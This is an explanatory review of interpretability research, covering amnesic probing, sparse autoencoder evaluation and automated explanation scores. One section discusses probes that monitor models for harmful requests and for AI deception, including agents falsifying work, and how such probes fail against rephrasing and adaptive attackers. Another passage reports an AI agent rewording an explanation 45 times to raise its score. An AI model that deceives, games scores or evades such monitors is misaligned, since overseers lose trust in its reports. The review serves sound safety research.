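Probes could identify the start of a phrase much more accurately than chance, but deleting that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Deleting information about the twelve parts of speech lowered its performance by 32 points, compared with 4 for deleting random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage (p = 0.87), though a sample of six could only have revealed a very strong correlation.

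The evidence on grammatical relations is weaker. Removing them meant deleting 738 directions from activations that have only 768 dimensions, which leaves almost nothing whichever directions are chosen. Elazar and colleagues repeated the test with the target word hidden, as it was in BERT's training, which lowered the starting accuracy to 57%. Word accuracy then fell to 4.67% whether they deleted grammatical relations or random directions. By their own rule, that is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. The result for the twelve parts of speech held up, with accuracy falling to 33.3%, compared with 54.6% for random directions. Grammatical words were affected most. Accuracy on conjunctions dropped from 78% to 4% (in one sentence, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate"), while accuracy on nouns dropped only from 43% to 34%.

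Hiding the word also showed that a probe's accuracy can be a misleading guide to which layers matter. Probes could recover parts of speech accurately only from BERT's last layers, but deleting that information did some of the greatest damage to the model's predictions around the third layer.

The results of amnesic probing depend on what the deletion removes. Elazar and colleagues caution that their method deletes only what a linear probe can find, and may also delete properties correlated with the intended one. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) supports the concern about correlated properties, showing that the probe gave some weight to other features even in a set-up designed to favour a clean result. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes grading a deletion on how completely it removes the property and how little else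 it changes. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), two gentler deletion methods passed the control tests for lost information that the original method failed.

### Probes for misuse and deception in current models

Developers now want probes that detect when a user asks for help with a crime or when a model deceives someone. For this purpose, it is more important that the probe still works on text unlike its training data than that the model uses the information.

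In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones, using the activations of seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. Every probe scored above 98% on held-out requests from the same collections. On two unfamiliar collections of harmful requests, scores ranged from 0% to 43.4%. The probes still correctly classified 79% to 95% of unfamiliar ordinary requests, so they were labelling most unfamiliar requests harmless.

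A simple classifier that counted words and short word sequences, without using any activations, scored between 84% and 100% on the familiar data. Wang and colleagues then had a language model rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same form, for example changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". Probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. When the researchers reworded the requests to change the form as well, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% on the two collections they tested. The probes had evidently learned the style of the harmful collection more than its content.

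Google DeepMind had a milder version of this problem with its probes for detecting when users ask Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Many probes average their scores over all the tokens, which dilutes a short harmful passage in a long document. Taking the highest score instead helped, and avoided the need to train on long prompts, which would have taken over ten times as much compute. The probes also needed more varied training data to handle other kinds of change in the input, and attackers who adapted to them still often succeeded. The best setup used the probe for clear cases and sent about 8% of prompts to a full language model. This made fewer errors than either alone, though the error bars were wide. Google has deployed probes of this kind.

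Results on deception look better, but the strongest one may not reflect deception. In *Caught in the Act* (2025), Boxo, Yoo and colleagues could not beat chance at detecting deceptive arguments in models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70–80% above 7 billion and more than 90% in versions trained to reason. In *Rift* (2026), by contrast, a probe on a 1.5-billion-parameter model separated lies from honest answers perfectly. The probe was trained only on lies about geography, but it worked equally well on science and history. *Rift* notes that the lies shared a template, which the probe may have learned instead of deception. That would also explain the perfect score on such a small model.

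Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes on Gemma 3 models scored above 0.96 AUROC on clean benchmarks but broke down when the text changed. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random deceptive example above a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing. When Kumar trained the probes on text in several styles, they averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles left out of training. Narrow training data had therefore caused much of the failure, and the activations contained information that a better-trained probe could find.

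A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss many cases when its false-alarm rate is kept low. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.979 on transcripts from Gemini agents. With the threshold set so that 2% of neutral turns raised a false alarm, it caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. The activations also came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed the transcripts afterwards, so even a perfect score could not have shown what the Gemini agents represented when they falsified their work.

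## Does better reconstruction at a given sparsity mean a better sparse autoencoder?

Better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably mean a better sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers have mostly judged new SAE designs by how accurately they rebuild a model's activations with a given number of active latents, and they found a fault in early SAEs this way. But an SAE can also score better by learning latents that are harder to interpret. In a large 2025 comparison, a design that reconstructed slightly worse than its rivals was much better at keeping separate concepts in separate latents.

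### How training balances reconstruction against sparsity

The basic design, the ReLU SAE, takes one token's activations at a time, as a list of numbers x. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe it with equations that amount to these:

h = ReLU(Ex + a)

x̂ = Dh + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The encoder multiplies x by a table of weights E, adds a list of constants a, and replaces negative results with zero (ReLU). The result, h, gives the activity of each latent. Each latent has a direction, which is a column of the decoder's table D. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each scaled by its latent's activity, plus another list of constants b.

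Training adjusts E, D, a and b to minimize a loss, which is the squared error between x and x̂ plus λ times the L1 penalty, the sum of all the latents' activities. Researchers want to keep L0, the number of active latents, low, but L0 changes in whole-number jumps and gives training no gradual slope to follow. The training objective therefore uses the L1 penalty as a smoother proxy for L0.

Researchers often convert squared errors to variance explained to make them comparable between models. They divide the SAE's error by the error from always predicting the average activation, then subtract the result from 1. A score of 0.8 means the SAE's error is a fifth of that baseline error.

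### How a score of 98% can hide a large loss

Variance explained shows how close the reconstruction is to the original numbers, but not whether the language model still works with it. To test that, researchers insert the reconstruction into the model in place of the original activations and measure its cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. They compare this with the loss after replacing the activations with zeros:

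loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0. Replacing the activations at one layer with zeros raises the loss to 12.0, and replacing them with the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 2.2. The SAE has recovered (12.0 − 2.2) / (12.0 − 2.0) = 98% of the loss. Yet the loss is 10% higher than the original, and the probability the model typically gives to the right token has fallen from 13.5% to 11.1%.

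The score is high because the model with zeros is so bad. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 and would still score 12%. If the baseline were a crude but working model with a loss of 4.0, the same SAE would score 90%.

OpenAI's largest SAE, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2% of the loss when its reconstruction was inserted into GPT-4. But *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Loss recovered can also miss changes in the probabilities the model gives to other tokens, because it depends only on the probability of the correct one.

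### Why researchers compared designs on a curve

Any SAE can reconstruct activations better by using more latents, so reconstruction means little without L0, the average number of latents active per token. Principal component analysis, for example, reconstructs activations perfectly if it keeps every component, but then nearly every component is active on every token. Researchers therefore train several SAEs of each design at different L0 values and plot reconstruction against L0. A design counts as an improvement if it reconstructs better at the same L0.

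The curve of reconstruction against sparsity was attractive partly because it needs no labelled data and distinguished designs that automated explanation scores often did not. Karvonen and colleagues say that because other tests were narrow in scope, many researchers fell back on the curve despite knowing its limitations.

The curve did help expose a fault in the ReLU SAE. The L1 penalty grows with each latent's activation, so training pushes all latent activations towards zero and the reconstruction comes out too small. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k most active latents for each token. At 32,768 latents, OpenAI's TopK SAEs reconstructed better than ReLU SAEs with the same L0. To check for shrinkage, the researchers kept the same latents active and searched for the activations that best reconstructed x. On average, these were higher than the ReLU SAEs' own activations but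 not higher than the TopK SAEs'. Correcting for shrinkage closed only part of the gap between the two designs.

OpenAI's results also gave some reason to trust reconstruction error more generally. When the researchers made the SAE larger at a fixed L0, reconstruction error and the damage to the model's predictions fell smoothly together.

An SAE whose latents only list its inputs, one latent for each, is useless, yet it has the best possible position on the sparsity-reconstruction curve, with perfect reconstruction at an L0 of 1. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* notes that with OpenAI's way of setting the initial weights, an infinitely wide TopK SAE would be optimal before any training.

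The argument about infinitely wide SAEs also affects comparisons between real ones. A wider SAE has more latents to choose from, which makes reconstruction easier, so the OpenAI researchers call it unfair to compare the reconstruction errors of SAEs of different widths.

### Errors of the same size do unequal damage

Squared error measures only the size of a reconstruction error. In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether errors of the same size also change a model's predictions equally. He replaced activations in GPT-2 small with an SAE's reconstructions and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. He then repeated the test with random points exactly as far from the original activations. The SAE's reconstructions changed the predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained only on the output of the model's attention components,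 the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7.

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) calls the SAE errors in Gurnee's result "pathological". Random points may be a lenient comparison, because a random direction in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional space is unlikely to line up with the few directions that matter most for a given prediction. Even so, the result shows that an error's size is a poor guide to its effect.

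*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that SAE errors are far from random. A linear function of the original activations could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Making an SAE wider reduces its average error, but larger SAEs still did poorly on mostly the same passages as smaller ones.

### Feature absorption: saving a latent by leaving a hole

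An SAE can become sparser without any reconstruction error and still become harder to interpret. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed in *A is for Absorption* that this happens when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies the feature "starts with S".

Suppose the model represents the features "starts with S" and "is the word 'short'" as directions s and w, which are at right angles and each have length 1. Its activation is s for "sun" and s + w for "short". An SAE with two latents can reconstruct both activations perfectly in two ways.

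| | Separate latents | Absorbing latents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 is active on | every word starting with S | every word starting with S except "short" |
| Latent 1's decoder direction | s | s |
| Latent 2 is active on | "short" | "short" |
| Latent 2's decoder direction | w | s + w |
| Active latents on "sun" | 1 | 1 |
| Active latents on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The encoder can leave the hole simply by giving latent 1 the direction s − w. Latent 1 then has an activation of 1 on "sun" and 0 on "short", where the two parts cancel. On "short", latent 2 supplies both directions.

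In a text with 100 words starting with S, five of them "short", the separate latents are active 105 times in total and the absorbing latents 100 times. Reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so the absorbing SAE does better on the sparsity-reconstruction curve because it is sparser. But a reader would naturally label its latent 1 "starts with S", which would be wrong for "short" because latent 1 is inactive on that word.

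Chanin and colleagues prove that training favours absorption in this setting. Let p be the share of tokens that are "short" and q the share that are other words starting with S. If δ measures the degree of absorption, from 0 for separate latents to 1 for full absorption, the two latents add this much to the L1 penalty on average:

p(2 − δ) + q

Increasing δ always lowers the penalty and keeps reconstruction perfect, so no reconstruction error offsets the gain. The proof allows decoder directions of any length, but training usually fixes their length at 1. With that restriction, full absorption would lower the penalty on "short" from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1, so the incentive to absorb would be weaker but still there.

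They also trained SAEs on artificial activations made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only together with another, the SAE learned the pattern in the right-hand column of the table.

The example of "short" comes from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. In one of them, latent 6510 is active on most words that start with S. Its F1 score for detecting these words is 0.81 out of 1, where both misses and false alarms lower the score. But latent 1085 is active on "short" instead of latent 6510. Latent 1085's decoder direction points towards "starts with S" about a fifth as much as latent 6510's does, but it is about five times as active on "short", so it contributes a similar amount.

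Chanin and colleagues then asked the model for the first letter of "short". Switching off latent 1085 hurt the model's answer far more than switching off any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" part from latent 1085's direction, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using that part of the latent to identify the first letter.

Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. This undermines the usual way of improving a position on the curve, which is to make SAEs wider to reconstruct better and sparser to lower L0. Absorption would be a serious problem if someone used a latent to detect deception, because the latent could look right on every example where it is active and still miss other cases of deception.

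The evidence for language models covers only first letters, where the right answers are easy to obtain. The measure Chanin and colleagues used also fails after layer 17 of the Gemma model, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to a later token. They think their figures are underestimates because they counted a case only when the main latents did not activate at all and one other latent clearly dominated.

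### When too few latents are active

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with fewer active latents than this learns the wrong features. Researchers who compare SAEs on a curve of reconstruction against L0 assume that they may choose any L0 as long as it is low enough.

In one experiment, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were trained on activations generated from 50 artificial features, with 11 active at a time on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11, meaning that 11 latents were active on average, learned all 50 features correctly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. With an L0 of 18, which was too high, many latents were still correct.

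With too few latents to cover the active features, an SAE can reduce its error by adding to each latent a little of the features that usually occur with its main one and subtracting a little of those that rarely do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry could end up with a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely appear together.

To test the sparsity-reconstruction curve, they built an SAE by hand with the 50 correct directions and limited it to 5 active latents. Its average squared error was 4.88, while the trained SAE with the same L0 had an error of 2.73, although its latents were wrong. A researcher comparing the two on the curve would reject the correct SAE. At L0 values of 1 and 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one. In a smaller experiment, where an average of two features were active, they started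 an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution.

Nobody knows the true number of active features in a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs. If each latent stands for one feature, most decoder directions should have almost no overlap with an arbitrary activation. For SAEs at many L0 values, they measured this overlap and the accuracy of probes limited to a few latents on more than 100 tasks. In one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, probe accuracy peaked at an L0 of around 200, just above the point where the overlap began to rise sharply. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded that most SAEs in common use have too few active latents.

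This conclusion is less certain than the result on artificial data. In the Gemma layer, the overlap measure was nearly flat over a long range that included its minimum, so it didn't identify an L0 of 200 by itself. In another layer, some latents seemed purer at an L0 of 750 than at 200 and others seemed more mixed, which suggests that no single L0 suits every latent.

Karvonen and colleagues instead recommend an L0 between 50 and 150 as a reasonable compromise. In their tests, a higher L0 improved reconstruction and reduced absorption, while a lower one often made latents easier for people to interpret. The disagreement is partly about what an SAE is for. Someone who wants a readable summary can reasonably accept some loss of accuracy, but if the aim is to recover the model's own features, an L0 that is too low produces the wrong features, however readable they are.

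### What happened when researchers tested SAEs on eight measures

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to test whether better reconstruction at a given sparsity brings the properties people want from an SAE. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 values from about 20 to 1,000. Each SAE took its input from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B or a layer of the much smaller Pythia-160M. Every SAE received the same training data in the same order.

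| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | whether the model still predicts text well with the reconstruction |
| Automated explanation score | whether a language model can predict a latent's activity from a description |
| Sparse probing | whether one latent, or a few, can identify a labelled concept |
| Absorption | how much of a first-letter feature is in latents other than the main ones |
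| Spurious correlation removal | whether switching off a few latents removes an unwanted concept |
| Targeted probe perturbation | whether switching off one category's latents affects only that category |
| RAVEL | whether changing one fact about a thing leaves its other facts alone |
| Unlearning | whether suppressing some latents removes dangerous biology knowledge and little else |

The last four test disentanglement, meaning whether different concepts have different latents. For spurious correlation removal, Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier on biographies in which, for example, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The classifier learns to use gender as well as profession. They then switch off the 20 latents most closely tied to gender and test the classifier on a balanced set of biographies. In an invented example, if accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, and a classifier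 trained only on profession reaches 90%, the SAE scores (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. In the RAVEL test, a good SAE would let researchers make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people in Paris speak French.

#### The design that lost on the curve

Among SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with 65,000 latents and an L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs had the best reconstruction. They work like TopK SAEs but share the active latents across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more than others. TopK SAEs came second, and Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of seven.

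In a Matryoshka SAE, smaller groups of latents are nested inside larger ones, and each group has to reconstruct the activations on its own. This should make absorption harder. If the smallest group has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short", its error would increase when the "starts with S" latent didn't fire on "short".

BatchTopK had the best reconstruction at a given sparsity, but Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures at L0 values between 40 and 200: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Their lead on absorption and spurious correlation removal was about 30–40%, much larger than the differences in reconstruction.

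The reconstruction ranking did sometimes match the other measures. The ReLU SAE had the worst reconstruction, and every other design also beat it on absorption and on three of the disentanglement measures. The ranking was less reliable for designs between the best and the worst. Gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, recovered more of the loss than P-annealing SAEs, which change the form of the sparsity penalty during training. But the P-annealing SAEs had consistently less absorption.

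#### What happened as the SAEs grew

Making the SAEs wider also improved some measures and worsened others. When Karvonen and colleagues went from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, scores for loss recovered and automated explanation generally improved for every design. Absorption got worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Scores for spurious correlation removal fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs. The Gemma Scope SAEs, which go up to a million latents, also tended to do worse on absorption, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation as they became wider.

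The researchers suspect that the decline comes from feature splitting, in which a wider SAE replaces one general latent with several specific ones. A "starts with L" latent might become one for capital L and another for lowercase l, so switching off a fixed number of latents removes less of the concept. To check whether the fixed number alone explained the decline, they varied it from 5 to 500, and most designs still got worse with width. ReLU and Matryoshka SAEs both improved, although ReLU SAEs started much lower.

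Training length may explain some of the decline. Every SAE in SAEBench was trained on 500 million tokens, regardless of width, but OpenAI found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to finish training grows roughly as its width to the power of 0.6. By that estimate, an SAE with 65,000 latents would need about five times as many tokens as one with 4,000. However, Karvonen and colleagues found that 16,000-latent SAEs reached most of their final scores on many measures within the first 50 million tokens, so training length is less likely to explain the whole decline.

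The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs often disappeared at L0 values above 200, and on Pythia-160M they had no advantage in spurious correlation removal. The researchers attribute the Pythia-160M result to the smaller model's weaker representations of concepts such as professions. Some of the eight measures are also noisy, which matters more for close rankings than for gaps of 30–40%.

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the sparsity-reconstruction curve is "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE. Their results support "not sufficient" well, but "necessary" is harder to reconcile with *Sparse but Wrong*, where the correct SAE had a worse reconstruction error than a wrong one whenever L0 was too low. In that range, a researcher who required a good position on the curve would reject the SAE with the right features.

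## What do automated explanation scores measure?

An automated explanation score is supposed to grade a latent by how well a language model can predict its activity from a written explanation. But the score also depends on the explanation, the model that makes the predictions and, most of all, the passages researchers choose for the test.

### How a latent gets its score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), applying it to single neurons. They ran text through GPT-2 XL, the model under study, and recorded where each neuron was active. GPT-4, as the explainer, then read the passages on which a neuron was most active, with the activations marked, and wrote a short explanation. As the scorer, GPT-4 read the explanation and some new passages without the activations, and predicted the neuron's activation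 on every token.

The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated. If a neuron has activations of 0, 0, 0 and 6 on the words "She tuned her violin", a scorer that predicts 0, 0, 0 and 9 gets a perfect score, because correlation ignores scale. OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons and reported that over 1,000 of them scored at least 0.8, while the vast majority scored poorly.

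An SAE can have millions of latents, and simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to write a prediction for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed scores that take less. They reasoned that a latent is inactive on nearly all tokens, so the scorer mostly has to predict whether it is active at all. In detection, the scorer reads the explanation and several passages, and says which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, every passage activates the latent and has some tokens marked, either the ones on which the latent is active or random ones. The scorer has to say which passages are marked correctly.

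If the explanation is "American football positions", for example, the scorer in detection should label a passage that mentions a quarterback as active. In fuzzing, it should accept that passage if "quarterback" is marked and reject it if "the" is marked. A scorer can do well at detection by recognising the general subject of a passage, but fuzzing also requires it to judge whether the right words are marked.

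The three scores are only partly correlated. Across 600 latents, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.70 between fuzzing and simulation, 0.73 between fuzzing and detection, and 0.44 between detection and simulation.

### A detection test with ten passages

Suppose a latent activates on the names of string instruments, most strongly on "violin". One explainer describes it as "string instruments", which is right. A second describes it as "the word 'violin'", which is too narrow, and a third as "music", which is too broad. A scorer that applies each explanation perfectly then judges ten passages, five of which activate the latent.

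| Five active passages | Five inactive passages | "String instruments" | "The word 'violin'" | "Music" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all mention a violin | random (cookery, tax, football, weather, computer code) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| two mention a violin, the others a cello, a guitar and a harp | random, as above | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| all mention a violin | about trumpets, flutes, drums, choirs and concert tickets | 10 | 10 | 5 |
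| two mention a violin, the others a cello, a guitar and a harp | about other music, as above | 10 | 7 | 5 |

The first row mixes the latent's strongest passages with random ones, as the simulation score usually does. All three explanations score ten out of ten, so this test cannot distinguish the right one from the wrong ones. Passages with weaker activations show that one explanation is too narrow, and related but inactive passages show that another is too broad.

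Testing an explanation on random passages rarely shows that it is too broad, because most text has nothing to do with any given latent. Suppose a latent activates only on passages about string instruments, which are one in every 1,000, and another ten are about some other kind of music. The explanation "music" fits eleven passages for every one that activates the latent, so it is right about 9% of the time. But five random inactive passages will include none about music 95% of the time, and "music" will then get a perfect score.

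Inactive passages that are easy to reject also inflate the score of a narrow explanation. If half the passages are active and the scorer rejects every inactive one, its accuracy is (1 + the share of active passages it identifies) / 2. An explanation that covers only 60% of a latent's active passages therefore scores 80%.

Paulo and colleagues saw the effect of narrow explanations when they scored each latent on 100 inactive passages and 100 active ones, with ten from each tenth of the latent's range of activations. Explanations written from the strongest passages alone scored lower on average than explanations written from a wider sample, and did worst on weakly active passages. A test on only the strongest passages would not have revealed this weakness. However, the wider sample sometimes produced explanations that were too broad to be informative. Paulo and colleagues also write that the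 choice of inactive passages needs more work.

### How often the best-scoring explanations were wrong

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, made a similar argument about the simulation score, which OpenAI had computed from five top-activating passages and five random ones. They imagined a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is explained as "years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but the score can drop only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 does, the chance of that is about 0.5%.

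They then tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. For each, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron was active. They also collected text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted the explanation. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the text that fitted its explanation, and only 50% of the text that activated it fitted the explanation. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

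Among these 300 neurons, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with the result of the new test. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range. The new test was also stricter in that it counted any activation above zero, while the simulation score depends mostly on strong activations. Even so, a reader who used these explanations to predict when a neuron would be active would often have been wrong.

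Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used the neurons as the explanations suggested. For instance, in a prompt that asked for one country's capital, they could take the neurons with explanations about locations and replace their activations with those from a prompt about another country. If those neurons carried the country's identity, the model should then name the other capital. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanation scores changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activity directly tracked the relevant words changed it much more often. OpenAI had acknowledged that its method explains only how a neuron responds to input text and doesn't cover the neuron's effects.

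These results concern single neurons in an old model. Paulo and colleagues found that SAE latents scored significantly higher than neurons, so the error rates may be lower for latents.

### Latents that stay silent on text that fits

Absorption is one reason why a latent may fail to activate on text that fits its explanation. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures how common such failures are, whatever the cause. It leaves out the written explanation, because otherwise a failure could come from a bad explanation instead of a bad latent. The method gives a language model 15 passages that activate a latent and asks for ten new ones like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

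One test used a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents. Most of the 1,347 latents with an automated explanation score of at least 0.9 were active on more than half of the new passages, but 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer, including 23 (2%) that were active on a fifth or fewer. Across all the latents analysed, the correlation between explanation score and sensitivity, the share of new passages on which a latent was active, was only 0.24.

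The generated passages that failed to activate a latent might have been poor imitations. To check, annotators compared 62 of them with passages that had succeeded, without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the failures and 83% of the successes indistinguishable from the real examples.

Explanation scores in SAEBench generally rose as SAEs became wider, but Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell with width for all seven SAE designs they took from the same collection, including the Matryoshka SAEs that had resisted absorption best. In Gemma Scope, average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 at 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 at a million. The true decline may be larger or smaller, because the test excluded latents that were rarely active or needed a long context, which removed about half of the latents at the smaller width and 79% at the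 larger.

### Nineteen failures in fifty explanations

Parkhamchuk and Payne ran Delphi, a program from the research group EleutherAI that writes explanations and scores them by detection and fuzzing, on the first 50 latents of a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents. They then judged each explanation by hand on five criteria, such as whether it covered most of the latent's activity, had clear boundaries and was short enough to read easily. Nineteen of the 50 explanations failed at least one criterion.

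Seven of the failures were too narrow or too broad. Two were factually wrong, including one that described a latent as active on "short substrings" when it was active on tokens ending in "u". Three were unclear or too long. One of these used 89 words to describe a pattern that a person described in 14.

The other seven described the input when the latent was better understood by its effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a latent that makes the model produce words about reputation. The text that activates it has no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6. Someone who wants to steer a model with a latent needs to know its effect, but simulation, detection and fuzzing test only the input.

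The 38% failure rate comes from two people who applied their own criteria to 50 latents from one SAE, and it includes explanations that were correct but hard to read. Without those, the rate is 32%. Parkhamchuk and Payne also write that Tian and colleagues found poor sensitivity in most interpretable latents, but the 6% figure does not support that claim.

They then compared the scores of three kinds of explanation for 27 latents. The first came from Delphi and the second from an AI agent that could test its ideas on new text. Experienced interpretability researchers wrote the third, after trying prompts and changing the latent's activation to see what the model did. The scores are percentages, and guessing would give about 50.

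| Who wrote the explanations | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 |
| AI agent | 80.9 | 76.5 |
| Human researchers | 58.0 | 58.9 |

Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scorer penalised careful explanations. For one latent, Delphi's explanation was the phrase "so far", which scored 97.5% on detection. The human explanation also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Weak activations make up more than 98% of a latent's activity and are much noisier than strong ones, so an accurate explanation needs qualifications that a scorer may apply poorly.

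The gap may have other causes. Some of the human explanations may have been worse than their writers believed, since the same project set the criteria and judged the results. Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote Delphi's explanations and did the scoring, so its own phrasing may have been easier for it to use. Earlier comparisons had different results. OpenAI reported in 2023 that people wrote better explanations than GPT-4, and Paulo and colleagues found that human and automated explanations scored about the same.

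The AI agent's behaviour supports the idea that the scores reward the wrong things. It rarely used its tool for testing a latent's effect on the output, because the results did not raise its detection or fuzzing scores. The tool might have caught the seven explanations that described only the input. On one latent, the agent tested four theories and then tried 45 rewordings of its explanation to gain 2%.

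### How much the score depends on the set-up

A score that changes every time someone runs the test is of little use, even if it measures the right thing. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores change between runs, using SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. The scores were simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity measures whether a latent's strong activations are confined to the concept in its explanation.

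They changed one part of the procedure at a time and scored the same latents again. To summarise the results, they used the intraclass correlation, which compares the differences between latents with the differences between repeated scores of the same latent:

intraclass correlation = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

The result is 1 if each latent gets the same score every time and 0 if the differences between latents are only noise, though an estimate can fall slightly below 0 by chance. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.5 are poor. Each cell below gives the figure for Pythia first, then Apertus.

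| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The collection of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| The random choice of active passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| The model that wrote the explanation | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| The wording of the explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

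Rewording an explanation made little difference to its score, except in fuzzing. Choosing different passages from the same collection made the scores of individual latents almost unrepeatable. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best-scoring latents from two random choices of passages overlapped about as much as chance would predict. This makes it unreliable to pick out a few latents to study because they scored highly.

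A latent may score differently on Wikipedia and on computer code for a good reason, such as being specific to code. But scores also changed between two collections of general web text, where that explanation is unlikely.

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that procedural choices account for more of the variance in explanation scores than the SAE's design does. For simulation on Pythia, the random choice of passages accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. The design's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where which collection of text was used accounted for 50%. They compared only a few designs at one layer of each model and describe the shares as approximate.

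Much of this noise affects single latents and should largely cancel in an average over a whole SAE. The average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. A team can therefore still compare two designs if it tests them in the same way and averages over enough latents. Comparing results across papers is riskier, because the average simulation score on Pythia ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on the text, even with the same SAE and scorer. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat the test with new random passages and report how much the scores change. Their study tests only whether the scores are repeatable, which they treat as a precondition for asking whether the scores are right.

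### Scoring without a written explanation

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, propose evaluating latents without explanations, which removes the need to choose an explainer and prompt. They call a latent interpretable if a person can tell passages that activate it from passages that don't, even if no one can put the pattern into words.

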